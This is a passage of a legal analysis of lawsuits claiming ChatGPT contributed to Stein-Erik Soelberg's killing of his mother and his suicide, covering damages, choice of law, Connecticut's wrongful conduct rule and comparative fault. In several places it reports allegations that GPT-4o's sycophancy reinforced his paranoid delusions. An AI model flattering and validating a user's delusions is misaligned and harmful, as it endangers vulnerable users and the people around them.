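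The survival claim covers Soelberg's own losses. Under *Code of Civil Procedure section 377.34*, as reproduced by Public.Law, the estate can recover only what he lost before he died, plus any punitive damages he could have won had he lived. That rules out the wages he would have earned later. Unless he had large medical bills in 2025, the claim would be worth little without damages for his pain and suffering, which California normally excludes.

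### The deadline three days later

The legislature had suspended that exclusion for suits filed from 1 January 2022 to 31 December 2025. Lyons sued on 29 December.

Senator John Laird tried to preserve the temporary rule. The first version of his bill would have permanently removed the limit on pain and suffering damages, as the Senate Judiciary Committee's *SB 29 (Laird)* (2025) explains. The Daily Journal described a weaker version that would have extended the rule only to January 2027. Neither became law in time, and DLA Piper's *SB 447 has expired* (2026) confirms that the old exclusion applies again to new suits. Kristie Carrier sued in June 2026, so she cannot use the temporary rule.

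Because Lyons included a survival claim from the start, she should be able to revise it and keep her original filing date. According to DLA Piper, the revised claim must rest on the same general facts and injuries.

She can therefore ask a jury to award damages for the months in which Soelberg believed that people close to him were trying to kill him, and for the pain of his final injuries, which CBS News describes as sharp force wounds to the neck and chest.

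If a judge ruled that the suicide was a superseding cause, the estate would lose its claim for the death but might still recover for Soelberg's months of fear, which came before the suicide. It would have to show that ChatGPT made his fear worse. OpenAI could answer that California restricts negligence claims for emotional distress without physical injury, and that Soelberg seems to have found the chatbot comforting.

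### Punitive damages

To recover punitive damages under section 3294 of California's Civil Code, a plaintiff must prove malice, oppression or fraud by clear and convincing evidence, a higher standard than "more likely than not". Malice includes "despicable" conduct by someone who knows of a danger to others and deliberately disregards it, even without wishing to hurt anyone. When the defendant is a company, the plaintiff must also show that an officer, director or senior manager took part in the conduct, authorised it or approved it afterwards.

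OpenAI's admission that it had no release test for sycophancy is useful evidence of carelessness, but Lyons would need evidence of more than carelessness, something like an email in which a senior manager acknowledged that GPT-4o was deepening users' psychosis and decided to keep it running to avoid losing subscribers. The obvious period to search for such evidence is the weeks after The New York Times's June 2025 article.

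The estate can recover punitive damages only through the survival claim. In *Grimshaw v. Ford Motor Co.* (1981), a Ford Pinto caught fire after a collision, killing the driver and badly burning her passenger. The passenger won punitive damages, but the driver's family could not because they were suing for wrongful death.

The amount of punitive damages would depend partly on what the jury awarded for Soelberg's suffering. In *State Farm v. Campbell* (2003), the US Supreme Court held that punitive damages of ten or more times the compensatory award are rarely constitutional. The three days that preserved the claim for pain and suffering may therefore have preserved most of the punitive claim too.

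### Orders to change ChatGPT

A private plaintiff who wins under the UCL can get money back from the defendant and an injunction, a court order to do something or stop doing it. She cannot get damages, as the California Supreme Court confirmed in *Korea Supply v. Lockheed Martin* (2003). The estate would probably get back only Soelberg's subscription fees, if he paid any.

The injunction is the more ambitious request, and a federal court is a poor place to seek it. In *City of Los Angeles v. Lyons* (1983), a motorist whom police had choked asked for an order restricting chokeholds. The US Supreme Court held that he could not seek one because he had not shown that the police were likely to choke him again. ChatGPT cannot harm Soelberg again, so his estate has an even weaker claim to an order protecting future users.

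A living plaintiff can obtain an order like Judge Kahn's, which required an alleged stalker's account to stay locked. The plaintiff in that case told the court that she was in "immediate danger" from a man just released from a mental health facility, Bloomberg Law reported. The federal rule doesn't apply to the bank, which is suing for Adams's estate in state court, but the bank would have to show that Adams lost money or property because of OpenAI's conduct, and nothing public suggests that she was a customer.

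OpenAI also withdrew GPT-4o from ChatGPT in February 2026, which leaves less for a judge to change. If the Lyons case leads to new safeguards, they are more likely to come from a settlement, in which OpenAI can agree to measures a federal judge could not order.

### Which state's law applies

A federal judge in a diversity case uses the choice-of-law rules of the state where the court sits. In California, the judge first asks whether the two states' laws differ on the point in dispute, and then whether each state has a real interest in applying its own law. If both do, the judge applies the law of the state whose interest would be harmed more if its law were not applied. California judges choose the law separately for each issue, so one state's law could govern the design claim and another state's the damages.

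The choice could change the outcome on several points:

| Issue | California | Connecticut |
|---|---|---|
| Children's loss of support and company | Recoverable | Generally not; the award is for the life Soelberg lost |
| His pain before death | Recoverable because of the filing date | Recoverable |
| His lost enjoyment of later years | Not recoverable | Recoverable |
| Punitive damages in a product case | Malice, oppression or fraud | Reckless disregard for safety, up to twice the other damages |
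| More than half the fault is his | Award shrinks | Ordinary negligence claim fails, but a product claim only shrinks |
| His own serious crime led to the harm | Bars negligence claims after a felony conviction | May bar a claim without a conviction |

Lyons can rely on *Hurtado v. Superior Court* (1974), a suit over a Mexican man's death in a California road accident. The California Supreme Court refused to apply a Mexican limit on damages because such a limit is meant to protect Mexican defendants, and the case had none. Connecticut similarly has little reason to protect a San Francisco company from paying a Connecticut family. OpenAI's terms of use also specify California law for disputes about the terms, but that clause may not cover every claim here.

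OpenAI could cite *McCann v. Foster Wheeler* (2010) to argue for Connecticut law. In that case, a man sued in California over asbestos he had breathed in Oklahoma decades earlier. The California Supreme Court applied an Oklahoma time limit that ended his claim, reasoning that a state has a strong interest in setting the rules for business done within its borders. Soelberg lived and died in Connecticut, but OpenAI designed ChatGPT mainly in California, which gives California a stronger interest than it had in *McCann*. California law therefore seems more likely to govern the product claims and most questions about damages. It is harder to predict which state's law will govern the consequences of the killing, because Connecticut has an obvious interest in how courts treat a homicide in Greenwich.

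### The killing under California law

Many people will find it wrong for Soelberg's estate to receive money over events in which he beat and strangled his mother. In 1996, California voters approved Proposition 213, which addressed a similar objection. The ballot summary, *Limitation on Recovery to Felons, Uninsured Motorists, Drunk Drivers*, described a ban on damages for "a convicted felon" whose injuries resulted from the crime.

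The resulting section 3333.3, in FindLaw's *California Code, Civil Code*, bars recovery only in actions for damages "based on negligence" and only if the plaintiff "has been duly convicted". Soelberg died before anyone could charge him, so on its plain words the section does not apply. It would not apply to the strict liability claims even if he had been convicted.

His children have a further answer, because a court could treat their losses as their own, whatever their father did. The Supreme Court of California took a similar view in *Horwich v. Superior Court* (1999), which concerned another part of Proposition 213 that stopped uninsured drivers from recovering for pain and suffering. It held that the family of an uninsured driver who had died could still recover for the loss of his care and company.

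OpenAI would have to rely on general principles. California's Civil Code includes the maxim that nobody can take advantage of his own wrong, and a judge might be receptive to it in a case this grim. But voters chose a specific rule that requires a conviction, and Lyons can argue that courts should not use a maxim to remove that requirement.

### The killing under Connecticut law

OpenAI would be in a stronger position under Connecticut law. In *Lee Greenwald v. David Van Handel* (FindLaw), a young man sued the social worker who had been his therapist from age seven to seventeen. He had told the therapist that he was looking at child sexual abuse images online, and he alleged that the therapist ignored it. Police raided his home two years after the therapy ended, and he sued over the distress and cost of a likely prosecution.

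The Connecticut Supreme Court threw out the suit in 2014. It drew on other states' wrongful conduct rule, which bars plaintiffs from recovering for injuries that result directly from knowingly and intentionally taking part in a serious crime. The court did not formally adopt the rule, but it held that making the therapist pay for the consequences of the plaintiff's crime would violate public policy. Police had not arrested Greenwald when he sued, so Soelberg's lack of a conviction would not protect his estate.

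The judges also cited several suits by psychiatric patients that resemble this one more closely. An Iowa woman convicted of murdering her former husband could not sue her psychiatrist for failing to prevent it. Indiana courts rejected a claim by a man found guilty of murder but mentally ill, whose doctor had released him from hospital. Calling the case a product claim would not necessarily help the estate either. An Alabama father could not sue a soft drink company over the death of his son, who had tilted a vending machine to steal drinks.

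In *Lastrina v. Bettauer* (2023), a Connecticut appeals court later read *Greenwald* broadly. A man with bipolar disorder had lied about having post-traumatic stress disorder to get a medical marijuana certificate. He used the drug daily, stopped taking his medication and was hospitalized with mania. His father sued the psychologist and doctor who had approved the certificate, arguing that his son's lies had not directly caused the wrong diagnosis. The court found the lies and the treatment intertwined. It also applied *Greenwald* to the medical harm, declining to limit it to legal consequences such as arrest and prosecution.

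Lyons's best reply is that Soelberg's delusions left him without the kind of intent these cases require. In a footnote in *Greenwald*, the court left open whether someone could recover for injuries from "nonvolitional criminal conduct", because the plaintiff had not claimed that he lacked criminal responsibility. Soelberg's estate could make that claim about him.

Connecticut treats a defendant as not criminally responsible if mental illness left him substantially unable to understand that his act was wrong or to control it. In *State v. Wilson* (1997), a man had shot an acquaintance's father because he believed the father was plotting to destroy him. The state's Supreme Court held that such a person might not appreciate that he is doing wrong if his delusion makes him believe that society, knowing the facts as he saw them, would not condemn him. A man convinced that his mother had repeatedly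 tried to murder him could fit that description closely.

Soelberg's drinking could undermine the insanity argument, because Connecticut does not allow that defence when voluntary drinking or drug use caused the mental illness. Jurors might also notice that Lyons was asking them to find Soelberg too ill to be responsible for killing his mother, while OpenAI was saying that an illness this severe would have led to his suicide anyway.

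Michigan's courts recognise exceptions to the wrongful conduct rule, and the judges in *Greenwald* did not decide whether Connecticut would adopt them. One exception applies when both sides broke the law and the defendant was more to blame, for example because it had undue influence over the plaintiff. Lyons could argue that OpenAI practised psychology without a licence and used a trusted position to strengthen the beliefs that led to the killing. The judges in *Greenwald* stressed that the therapist had not induced the crime. Soelberg's estate alleges that ChatGPT induced the killing, although his public chats contain no instruction to attack anyone.

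### How the reason for the suicide affects the bar

The court in *Greenwald* also said the rule would not apply to injuries from negligent treatment of a mental illness if they were independent of the plaintiff's crime. Soelberg's months of fear before 5 August would fall within this exception. So would a suicide that resulted directly from his delusions, since suicide is not a crime in Connecticut.

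If Soelberg killed himself out of remorse or fear of prison, the estate's case would be much weaker. His death would then be a consequence of the killing, and a court could refuse to compensate anyone for it unless he was not responsible for the crime. Lyons has an incentive to argue that ChatGPT led to the killing and the killing led to the suicide, because but-for causation is easier to prove that way. But under Connecticut law, she could lose the case by making that argument. The bank's allegation that Soelberg hoped to rejoin the chatbot in the afterlife would help her more, if the evidence supports it.

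There is also reason to doubt that a California court would apply Connecticut's rule. In *Greenwald*, the judges quoted Justice Louis Brandeis on the need to preserve the judicial process "from contamination", but Connecticut's interest in the integrity of its own courts does not obviously extend to a court in San Francisco.

### Comparative fault

Even if the killing does not bar the suit, jurors can reduce the award by Soelberg's share of the blame. California adopted this approach for negligence in *Li v. Yellow Cab* (1975) and extended it to strict product liability in *Daly v. General Motors* (1978). The reduction applies to both the children's wrongful death claim and the estate's claim.

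Suppose, hypothetically, that the jury values the losses at $4 million and finds Soelberg 70% at fault. If the award is reduced in proportion to his fault, OpenAI would pay the remaining 30%, or $1.2 million. Under Connecticut's negligence statute it would pay nothing, because his share exceeds half. But Connecticut's separate statute for product cases reduces the award without that cut-off, so recovering the $1.2 million could depend on whether ChatGPT is a product.

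The percentage is very hard to predict. In the California suicide cases, one jury assigned the man who died none of the responsibility and another jury assigned 35% to the man in its case, but neither man had killed anyone. The jury in the Lyons case should consider the killing only as far as it contributed to Soelberg's own death, because his estate is not claiming damages for his mother's death. Jurors who have seen the evidence of how she died may struggle to keep the two deaths separate.

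### How the two estates' claims could overlap

Judge Seeborg did not accept OpenAI's complaint about double recovery as a reason to stop the federal case, according to The Answer San Diego. He was probably right about ordinary damages, because Soelberg's fear and Adams's injuries are different harms, and each estate can claim only for its own.

The same people may still benefit from both cases. Associated Press' *Open AI, Microsoft face lawsuit over ChatGPT's alleged role in Connecticut murder-suicide* (2025) includes a photograph of Soelberg's son, Erik, with Adams, supplied by the lawyers for her estate. This suggests he may be on good terms with the people bringing the Adams case, but it does not establish that he is an heir. If he is, receiving money for the loss of both his father and his grandmother would not be double payment.

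Punitive damages are more likely to overlap, because both estates seek them from OpenAI for largely the same decisions about GPT-4o. California courts let a defendant tell the jury about punitive damages it has already paid for the same conduct. The estate that reaches a verdict second could therefore receive less.

Adams's estate could also sue Soelberg's over the killing. The Senate Judiciary Committee notes that California law preserves claims against a dead person as well as claims the person could have brought. If Adams's estate did sue, an award from OpenAI might be the largest asset available to pay its claim. In California, it could collect from the survival damages but not from the wrongful death damages, which belong to the children.

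California's rules on shared fault give the bank a reason to consider a claim against Soelberg's estate. Each defendant pays only its own share of damages for losses such as pain and lost companionship, as the Supreme Court of California explains in *Hamid Rashidi v. Franklin Moser* (2014). If the state jury put most of the blame for Adams's death on Soelberg, OpenAI would avoid most of those damages, and the bank could collect Soelberg's share only from his estate. The bank may have run out of time, because California generally allows one year from a person's death to sue the estate. Connecticut allows two, which would give the bank until August 2027. No public report suggests it has made such a claim.
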